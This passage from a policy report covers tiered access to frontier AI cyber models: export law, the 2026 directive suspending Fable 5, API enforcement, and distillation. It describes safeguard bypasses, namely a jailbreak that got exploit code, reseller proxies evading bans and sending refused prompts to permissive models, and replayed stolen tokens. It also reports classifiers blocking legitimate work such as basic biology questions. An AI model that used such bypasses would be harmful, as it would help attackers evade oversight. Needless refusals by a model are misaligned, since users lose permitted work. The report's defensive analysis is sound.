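Access tiers should do less damage, because they restrict a tool and leave its users free to share many of their findings. OpenAI says it wants participants to share what they discover, and Anthropic allows them to report flaws through coordinated disclosure. But the recipient may be outside the programme. If a power company's red team finds a flaw in a controller and sends the manufacturer working attack code, the manufacturer's engineers can't join the team's workspace to study it. If Claude blocks their questions, they have to apply for access themselves. Meanwhile, other utilities that use the same controller may not hear about the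 flaw. A testing firm may have even less freedom to share, because its contracts can forbid it to tell one client what it found at another.

The developer may be the only party that can see that several customers have found the same flaw. But customers accept logging so that the developer can look for misuse, and many would object if it passed on details of flaws they hadn't fixed. When customers apply for access, the developer could ask for permission to alert the software's maker.

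The commission recommended that agencies separate information from the sources and methods behind it, and write the most shareable version first. Defenders could likewise send all affected organizations the vulnerable version numbers, signs of an attack and a temporary workaround, but give the attack code only to those who need it to test the fix. Even the shareable version would help attackers find the flaw, so defenders should normally send it to the software's maker first.

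## Licensing access across borders

The maker of a flawed industrial controller and the engineers who can repair it may be in another country. A developer that sends a tool or know-how across a border may need a US export licence in addition to doing its own vetting. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes.

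### How a licence decision works

The exporter first checks whether the regulations cover the item. The regulations exclude published information and software, meaning anything the public can get and is free to pass on. If the item is covered, the exporter looks for it on Commerce's control list, where each entry has a five-character number. The most advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, in which 3 is the category (electronics) and A is the group (equipment). Items without their own entry rarely need a licence.

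The exporter next checks the destination, since an item that can go freely to Canada may need a licence for China. The exporter then checks who will use the item and for what. Some companies are on a list that means nearly everything sent to them needs a licence. Some uses, such as military intelligence in China or Russia, can require a licence even for items that aren't on the control list. Advanced chips also need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

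Even when an export needs a licence, an exception may apply, for example for close allies. If none does, the exporter must request a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which normally consults the Defense, State and Energy Departments and can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider some chip sales to China case by case. The conditions listed in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* include testing by a third party in the United States, checks on the customer, and safeguards against remote use by others.

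A 1995 executive order gives the agencies up to 90 days to settle an ordinary export licence application. By AISI's figures, an open-weight model catches up with a restricted one in four to seven months, so a review that took the full 90 days would use up three of those months.

### A French engineer at an American bank

Suppose a French software engineer works on a visa at a bank in New York and wants to use a restricted model. Under the regulations, giving her controlled technology or source code would be a deemed export to France, because France is her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If she had a green card, she wouldn't count as a foreign person, and the bank could treat her like an American colleague.

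If the bank held a copy of the model's weights and let her work with them, it would have to answer all the questions above. But if she only sends prompts to the developer's computers, it's doubtful that anyone has exported anything.

She might also use the model without knowing it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that internal tools, coding software and automated agents can pass an employee's requests to a controlled model. The bank would need to find every such connection, including fallback settings that switch models automatically.

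### Model weights on the control list

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule, gave model weights a control number in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The number, 4E091, placed them in category 4 (computers) and group E (technology). The control covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the control on a closed model would end once open-weight models overtook it. Another exception let developers send weights to companies in certain allied countries, including France.

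The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to measure, and the developer knows it before anyone tests the model. But it's a crude guide to danger, because models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in their ability to hack.

Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. In a May 2026 legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations because Commerce had not completed the process for removing it, although many accounts since the announcement say that Commerce rescinded it. BIS had sent a final rule to the White House for review in February and withdrawn it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws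 AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The licence requirement for weights therefore formally remained in place but was not enforced. A later administration could probably revive it faster than write a new one.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Entry 4E091 would not have affected ordinary users of Claude or ChatGPT, who never receive the weights. To restrict these users, BIS has to treat the use of a model on someone else's computer as an export. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

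Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, as BIS said in 2016, potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. The deemed-export rule also covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run. An expert can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet the government doesn't treat handing over object code as a release of the source. By the same reasoning, an answer from a model shouldn't count as a release of the model just because distillation is possible.

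The House of Representatives appears to share this reading. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

A narrower theory is that export controls cover some of the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that this arguably includes outputs that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Commerce already controls technology for developing "intrusion software", but exempts vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Requiring a licence only for particular answers would not affect most users, but the developer would have to identify those answers reliably, and classifiers still make mistakes.

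The exclusion for published software may help developers less than they hope. Harvard Law Review calls the exclusion a plausible defence for Anthropic because the public could use Fable 5. But users never received a copy of the model, and Anthropic could hardly argue both that it had published the model and that using it transfers nothing. The exclusion works much better for open-weight models because anyone may copy and share the files.

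Export law thus fits weights well but may not reach hosted access.

BIS can partly avoid this limit by regulating hardware. The safeguards against remote use that Baker McKenzie describes are conditions for a licence to export the chips, so BIS doesn't have to show that renting out their computing power is itself an export.

### A voluntary preview, then an order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the executive order that set up the classified threshold for cyber abilities. The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, which officials had 60 days to design, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The two then choose those partners together. The order states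 that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorizes a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic received Commerce's directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

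The directive was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor exports to specific customers in China, but Commerce had never used one to bar every foreign national in the world.

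The letter cited two legal authorities, as Mayer Brown explains. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which makes it a poor basis for restricting a French engineer at an American bank. Section 4817(b)(1) is better suited to controlling a new technology, but it doesn't establish that using a hosted model is an export.

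The executive order's promise of no mandatory licensing didn't prevent any of this, because it limited only how officials could interpret that section of the order, and Commerce acted under older powers. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

### The disputed evidence

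Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

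Anthropic said that the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models pose, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

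Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but other researchers could easily repeat its test. If Kimi could do the same work, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 protected very little. The government's stronger argument is that only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so a better bypass might unlock abilities that no rival model has. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method didn't do that. The method justified testing the safeguards urgently, but it was a weak reason to withdraw the model worldwide.

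The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would score very low on added ability.

### Approved customers first

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports that it removed the licence requirement for a list of named organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter covered only Mythos 5, so the version with fewer safeguards came back before the safer one, Fable 5. That sequence is understandable because officials could name the organizations that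 would receive Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was for the general public.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day, but only for about 20 customers approved by the government. OpenAI said that Sol didn't cross the company's own risk threshold, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). It limited the release at the government's request, not under a directive. The request came two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding who got the newest models with "No law. No process. No oversight." The GPT-5.6 models became more widely available in July.

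Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time. Blocked requests go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, and some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

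Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards
- prompt notice of significant bypasses and misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the industry

In practice, these served much the same purpose as licence conditions, although there was no longer a licence requirement. An ordinary licence, however, would have involved a formal application and a review by several departments.

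No court has ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, but it dropped the case after access was restored, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

For the French engineer, the rules changed three times in three weeks:

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
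|---|---|---|
| 9–11 June | No licence needed | No licence needed, if the bank was a Glasswing partner |
| 12–25 June | Licence needed; off for everyone | Licence needed; off for everyone |
| 26–29 June | Licence needed; off for everyone | No licence needed, if the bank was on the approved list |
| From 30 June | No licence needed; back online on 1 July | No licence needed, if the bank was admitted to the programme |

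### Nationality as a tier

Nationality is a poor predictor of what someone will do with a model. Under the directive, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a French engineer defending an American bank could not. Rozenshtein points out that shutting out Anthropic's foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. RUSI observes that allies learned they could lose a leading model overnight.

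Nationality is also expensive to check. A network address suggests where a user is but not their citizenship, since an American may be in Paris. At $5 per identity check, the price assumed earlier for vetting defenders, checking 100 million users would cost $500 million. Many people would also refuse to show a passport to use a chatbot.

Governments still have some reason to ask about an applicant's nationality. A foreign state can put pressure on its citizens and companies, which is why officials consider foreign influence when they grant clearances. Anthropic addresses this danger more directly by checking whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access. Lutnick also moved away from nationality in his second letter, which approved organizations, including their foreign employees.

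Developers can prepare for another such order without checking every user's passport. In the upper tiers, where the number of users is capped, employers could record which of their users are foreign persons under export law, and the developer could then block only those accounts if it had to. If this system had been in place in June, Anthropic might have kept Mythos 5 running for the American staff of its Glasswing partners. Employers would need legal advice first, because US law limits how far they can treat workers differently based on citizenship.

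### The precedent of encryption

The US government tried a similar division with encryption software in the 1990s. It treated strong encryption as a munition until 1996, when it moved most commercial products to the Commerce Department's control. Companies could readily export only weakened versions, often with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to foreigners. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with the weaker version in eight days by trying possible keys on a network of computers.

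Programmers outside the United States could write strong encryption because the mathematics was public. In January 2000 the US government dropped most of its restrictions on exporting encryption. A leading AI model is much harder to reproduce than an encryption program, so controls should delay its spread for longer, but AISI's measurements suggest a delay of months rather than years.

The encryption controls also produced the best-known court case on software as speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal district court held that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops people from speaking without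 official permission. The panel limited its reasoning to source code that scientists use to exchange ideas. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so Bernstein's victory doesn't bind other courts.

### What the First Amendment protects

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use this case and later ones to ask which AI restrictions would survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. They favour restricting dangerous models and want laws that courts will uphold.

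They think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. Weights are billions of numbers that control what a machine does, and engineers don't use them to discuss ideas with each other. In this respect they resemble object code, which the Ninth Circuit panel didn't extend protection to. The First Amendment probably does cover training algorithms, because people write, teach and debate them.

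Mark and Scher consider the objection that function and expression are harder to separate in a language model than in a building. An architect can distinguish a skyscraper's lift shafts from its decoration, but a language model's function is to produce language. The objection has some force against rules about what a model may say, but less against a rule about sending a file of weights abroad, because that rule applies whatever the model says.

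A model's answers probably have constitutional protection, though the model has no rights. Mark and Scher regard the answers as an extension of the user's own speech, even when the user can't predict the wording. The Supreme Court has also protected people's right to receive speech, including foreign propaganda. Requiring a licence for a deemed export is therefore constitutionally riskier than requiring one for an ordinary export, because a foreign engineer in New York is under US jurisdiction and can claim some protection that a user in Paris probably can't.

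The form of the restriction also matters. To forbid publication outright, the government must show that it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the standard from the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher expect a scheme for classifying AI research to face this test, and few restrictions have ever passed it. A licensing scheme has a better chance if it has four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
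- prompt decisions
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify each refusal

The June directive would have done badly on this list. It set no standard for Anthropic to meet and no deadline for a decision. In practice, Anthropic had to convince officials that its model was safe. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies.

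A licensing scheme may not need these safeguards if a court decides that it regulates software's function rather than expression. Since Bernstein's case, courts have upheld restrictions on code for making untraceable guns and an engineer's prosecution for exporting nuclear simulation software. But a rule requiring developers to block instructions for biological weapons would depend on the content of the text, so it might have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a restriction narrowly tailored to it.

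Mark and Scher believe the government could pass even that test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack. The comparison supports refusing a model to a named hostile organization, but it offers much less support for a directive that covers every foreigner.

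Congress could remove many of these doubts. The Supreme Court now expects agencies to have clear authorization from Congress before they decide questions of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher concluded in 2025 that no agency had such authority over the release of AI models. The Remote Access Security Act would solve only part of the problem, because it covers remote use of items already subject to export controls. Congress or BIS would still have to specify which models those are. A law that also set standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would stand a much better chance in court than another letter.

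## Enforcing tiers through an API

Approval for a user may come from a developer's own reviewers or from a government letter. Either way, the developer's computers have to apply it to every request, usually within seconds and without human review.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the penetration tester's employer has access to Daybreak Red, OpenAI's upper tier, and has separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. She uses a program to request attack code through the API. The first three steps below are based on account rules that OpenAI publishes, and the later steps are typical of hosted models.

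1. Login. Her program presents an API key. Members of the public can use an ordinary key or password, while people with individual Daybreak access must have registered a physical security key.
2. Account permission. The service checks that OpenAI has approved the company and that an owner of the company's account has switched Daybreak on for this project. The manager of a single project can't do that, and the account's default project is never eligible. For GPT-6 Cyber, the request must also come from an approved network address.
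3. Request setting. The request has to ask for Daybreak explicitly. If it doesn't, a model such as GPT-6.1 Terra applies its standard safeguards, even for a Red customer.
4. Check on the request. A classifier labels what she is asking for. A label such as "exploit development" would lead to a block for the public but not for a Red user. Other labels, such as extortion, would lead to a block for everyone.
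5. Model. The public gets a general model trained to refuse such work. Red users can choose a general model that refuses less often or one trained for security.
6. Check on the answer. A classifier examines the text as the model produces it. This can catch a request that looked harmless but led to a harmful answer.
7. Block or fallback. If a check fails, the service refuses the request, slows it down or passes it to a weaker model.
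8. Log and review. The developer records the exchange, unless the customer has an exemption, and software or investigators may examine it later.

Login and permission checks rely on facts a computer can verify, so they fail mostly when an unauthorized person has a valid key. Classifiers can be wrong even when the user is authorized, because their outputs are estimates.

Under OpenAI's defaults, an administrator who forgets a setting ends up with less access instead of more. Changes to a project can take up to 15 minutes to reach the whole system, so an administrator who discovers a stolen key should both switch Daybreak off and delete the key.

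A fallback to a weaker model is less annoying than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, but it works badly for long tasks that only the stronger model can finish. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Fried reports that ChatGPT and Codex users may be asked to review a flagged action, but a task running through the API stops. A company that leaves an agent running overnight through the API might not discover until morning that it has stopped.

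People who are blocked from using a stronger model can also turn to the weaker one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a researcher in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher sent thousands of messages, all to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on better models block such work. Anthropic judged that the two models had provided mostly clerical help. A fallback to a weak model is safe only as long as the help it gives with dangerous work stays mostly clerical.

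### Three places to put the restriction

Anthropic's three tiers offer the same models but differ in what the classifiers let through. This is the cheapest design, since the developer trains one model and can change the rules for a single customer. But the dangerous capabilities stay in the model, so anyone who gets a request past the classifiers can use them. Classifiers also have to run quickly, so they are often less capable than the model they check and can miss content that the model can interpret.

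A developer could instead train a separate model for each tier. If the public model had never learned about pathogens, no prompt could extract that knowledge. But training costs rise with each combination of permissions, and four sensitive fields could require up to 16 models. OpenAI uses separate models in a more limited way. GPT-6 Cyber adds security training for selected customers, but the public version of Astra still has dangerous abilities, which safeguards restrict.

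A third design controls access within a single model. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposed sorting a model's answers into categories by field and risk, and matching each category to a credential. Anyone could ask about basic biology, but a question about gene-editing protocols would require an identity check, and one about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. The service would refuse sensitive questions by default, so an attacker couldn't get around it just by splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones.

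Wybitul estimated that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. That seems a tolerable burden in biology. The share would be much higher in cybersecurity, because so many people use AI models for programming.

To recognize the categories, Wybitul suggested giving the model a small "expert module" for each sensitive field. The developer would train these modules with gradient routing, a technique that controls which of the model's weights each batch of training text can adjust, so that knowledge from virology papers ends up in the virology module. The model would also learn to switch on a module when it needs that module's knowledge. The service would detect this, check the user's credentials, and stop the answer if they were missing. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose access to its knowledge.

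### What researchers have tested since

The proposal was entirely theoretical. A year later, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method called GRAM. They added small modules to each layer of a model, next to a larger core that is always on. For an input *x*, the output of this part of the layer is:

core(*x*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + …

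Here *E*₁ is the module for the first field, and *m*₁ is 1 if the user has permission for that field and 0 if not. In the main experiment, training on text from a sensitive field always updated that field's module but updated the core only half the time. In training on general text, the researchers switched on a random module in a fifth of batches so that the core would work equally well with or without one.

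Each model's score compares it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 in virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. Ideally, a model would score at least 1 in permitted fields and 0 in forbidden ones.

In a small trial on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on permitted topics, compared with 0.96 for separately trained models. On one forbidden topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and the separate models 0.65. Neither score is close to 0, probably because predicting a story about a deadline mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English.

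Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters, using virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the restricted fields. GRAM roughly matched five separately trained models with a fifth of the training compute. It also resisted an attempt to restore the restricted knowledge with a small amount of further training, about as well as models never trained on that knowledge. An older method, which tries to erase knowledge after training, mostly failed this test.

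GRAM had two further advantages over its closest rival, which trains a small add-on for each field after the core is finished:

- Users could have several modules on at once without the model getting worse, which matters for someone with permission in both biology and cybersecurity.
- It coped better with unlabelled data. When the researchers labelled only half of the training text, GRAM scored 0.60 in forbidden fields, while both the add-ons and the separately trained models scored 0.85.

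The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and forbidden knowledge became harder to recover as the models grew. But leading models are far larger, and the researchers ran each of the two biggest sizes only once. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out tasks. They also don't know whether the separation persists after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

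GRAM also tests only half of Wybitul's idea. The developer decides in advance which modules to switch on, so the model never has to detect sensitive questions. This is arguably simpler and safer, because there is no detector to fool. It would suit a division between fields, such as letting a hospital's red team use the cybersecurity module but not the virology one. It is much less promising for separating Anthropic's Defense and Red Team tiers, where developers will still need classifiers because analysing an attack and writing one draw on the same knowledge.

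### Harmful requests let through, honest work blocked

Users have repeatedly got round the safeguards on leading models, and developers now assume that some attempts will succeed. Each available figure covers only part of the path a request takes.

| Safeguard | Harmful requests let through | Legitimate work blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's own refusals | 8.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, using prompts designed to get round the rules | – |
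| Fable 5's classifier for the method Amazon found | Under 1 per cent | More harmless coding requests than before |
| Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards, no programme access | None of 50 security tasks | All 50, if the user was authorized |
| Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards, Defense Access | 4 of 50 | 46 of 50, if the user was authorized |
| An Anthropic classifier from 2025 | – | About 0.5 per cent of queries |

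The 8.5 per cent figure for Astra doesn't account for OpenAI's classifiers and account checks, so it overstates the danger from a single attempt. But it understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the model's refusals, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore need to respond to repeated attempts from an account, as well as to each request.

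The same 50 tasks appear in both columns for Opus 5.5 because the test doesn't identify the user. The safeguards' error rate on these tasks is 0% if the user is a criminal and 100% if she is a tester with permission. This is the main argument for tiers, but it also means a developer can't publish one meaningful error rate for all users.

The 0.5 per cent rate of wrongly blocked legitimate requests comes from Wybitul. It is too old to describe today's stricter classifiers but is useful for a rough calculation. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 legitimate ones. As with vetting applicants, the number of legitimate requests blocked for each harmful one rises as attackers become rarer, which justifies looser settings for vetted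 users as long as the vetting works.

Small error rates are a bigger problem for agents. If each request has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, an agent that sends 200 requests in a task has a 63 per cent chance of triggering at least one. In practice the false alarms would cluster, with some projects triggering them constantly and others never.

Anthropic's September report shows what its biology classifiers miss. The classifiers blocked every exchange connected with a grant application for making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. But they let Claude Opus 5 draft, in about an hour, a complete application for research on relatives of smallpox, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. They also did little to stop two researchers working on venoms and toxins. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known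 biological weapons, and the researchers were working on new compounds that could become drugs or poisons.

Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells such access, but its cases support it, since the work looked like a plausible medical project and a better classifier would not have changed that.

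### Stolen tokens and keys

After someone logs in, their browser stores a session token, a piece of data that shows the service they have already done so. Anyone who copies the token can often use the account without a password or a second login step. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes what the identity company Okta found in one batch of stolen data, which criminals released on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August. It came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and included:

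- 555 tokens that were probably for logging in to AI services
- 2,937 encrypted tokens, most of them set by OpenAI, which a thief can use without decrypting them
- 24 working API keys for four AI services

Across all services, 1,843 of the tokens had not expired on the day of the release. Probably few, if any, belonged to members of a restricted programme, because there are so few members. But the batch shows how a criminal could get past an access tier without applying for access.

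Criminals have already stolen and used keys to ordinary AI accounts. Anthropic suspects that one set of thieves belongs to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took keys from their victims' software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. If the victim had replaced its keys every seven days, as Anthropic requires in its programme, the thieves could have used that key for at most a week, though they might have stolen the next one if they still had access to the same machine.

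### Resold access and false identities

People whom the developer would turn away can also buy access from resellers, or proxies, which open large numbers of accounts with false names and stolen cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its customers' traffic to make misuse harder to spot. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it with another.

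The scientists who applied for the virus grant reached Claude through a platform of this kind, which served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service that kept no record of the content. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The operator also built its own fallback, which sent another company's more permissive model the prompts that Claude would refuse.

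People can split a task across companies as well as accounts. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps, while other companies' models made the pictures and suggested replies for its human workers. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app. No single developer could see the whole fraud in its own logs, so Anthropic had to share what it found with the others. Vetting would help here only if every developer with a suitable model required it.

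### Distillation

Some resellers' largest customers are AI companies that want to train their own models on Claude's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this, and in September it described campaigns by seven.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
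| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one campaign |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | – |

The other two companies in the September report got their material less directly. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company.

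Lawfare reports that Anthropic had earlier told US lawmakers that Alibaba conducted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day, compared with 1.6 million a day for May to July. Alibaba may have sped up, or Anthropic may have become better at recognizing its traffic.

Per-account usage limits would not have stopped this. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 850 per account, which an ordinary company's coding agents could also reach.

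Anthropic competes with these companies and has a commercial reason to present copying as a security threat, but the US government has made the same accusation. In April the White House accused China of campaigns to extract American AI abilities (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies, five of which are also in Anthropic's reports, and said the campaigns had been going on since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

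Distillation can undermine access tiers even when the copied answers are harmless. Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can become more dangerous in biology or cybersecurity even if those answers contain little about either subject, because general reasoning helps with both. The new model doesn't inherit the stronger model's safeguards. A developer could therefore block every request for attack code and still help a rival build a model that writes it. AISI found that Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on short cyber tasks. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that ability came from distillation, but the practice probably shortens the head start that restrictions give defenders.

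When it disclosed the first campaigns in February, Anthropic said it had already tightened verification for student accounts, start-ups and its security research programmes, which fraudsters had exploited most. It was also sharing technical evidence with other developers and cloud companies. In September it described several further measures:

- It tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them, so that it can act against all of them together.
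- It strengthened its classifiers for detecting distillation when it launched Fable 5.
- Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text.
- With Fable 5.1, new API accounts can no longer alter the earlier parts of a conversation that led to Claude's reasoning.
- Accounts that show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country may have to verify an identity or lose access.

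Bans alone have had limited success. When Anthropic shut down one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. One company tried more than 12,000 requests to find ones that would reveal Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

Restricting the ability itself worked better. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up because of the safeguards, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use.

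### What each countermeasure buys, and its price in privacy

| Countermeasure | Protects against | Doesn't protect against | Price in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | A fake login page | Malware that copies the session token afterwards | Small: the developer may learn which model of key a person uses |
| Short-lived keys | Long use of a stolen key | Theft of the next key from the same machine | Almost none |
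| Approved addresses, or sessions tied to one device | Use of a stolen token from elsewhere | An intruder working from inside the company | The developer learns where staff connect from |
| Identity checks | Cheap replacement of banned accounts | Bought or borrowed identities | A real name attached to every request |
| Retention of requests and answers | Misuse that shows only over many requests | Work done with another model | The developer holds the customer's secrets |

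Developers should require short-lived keys in every tier, since they inconvenience users little beyond making some work for administrators. Developers should also require strong login, but Okta's findings show why it isn't enough without limits on where a token works. Strong login can also lock out honest people. For example, an OpenAI user who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

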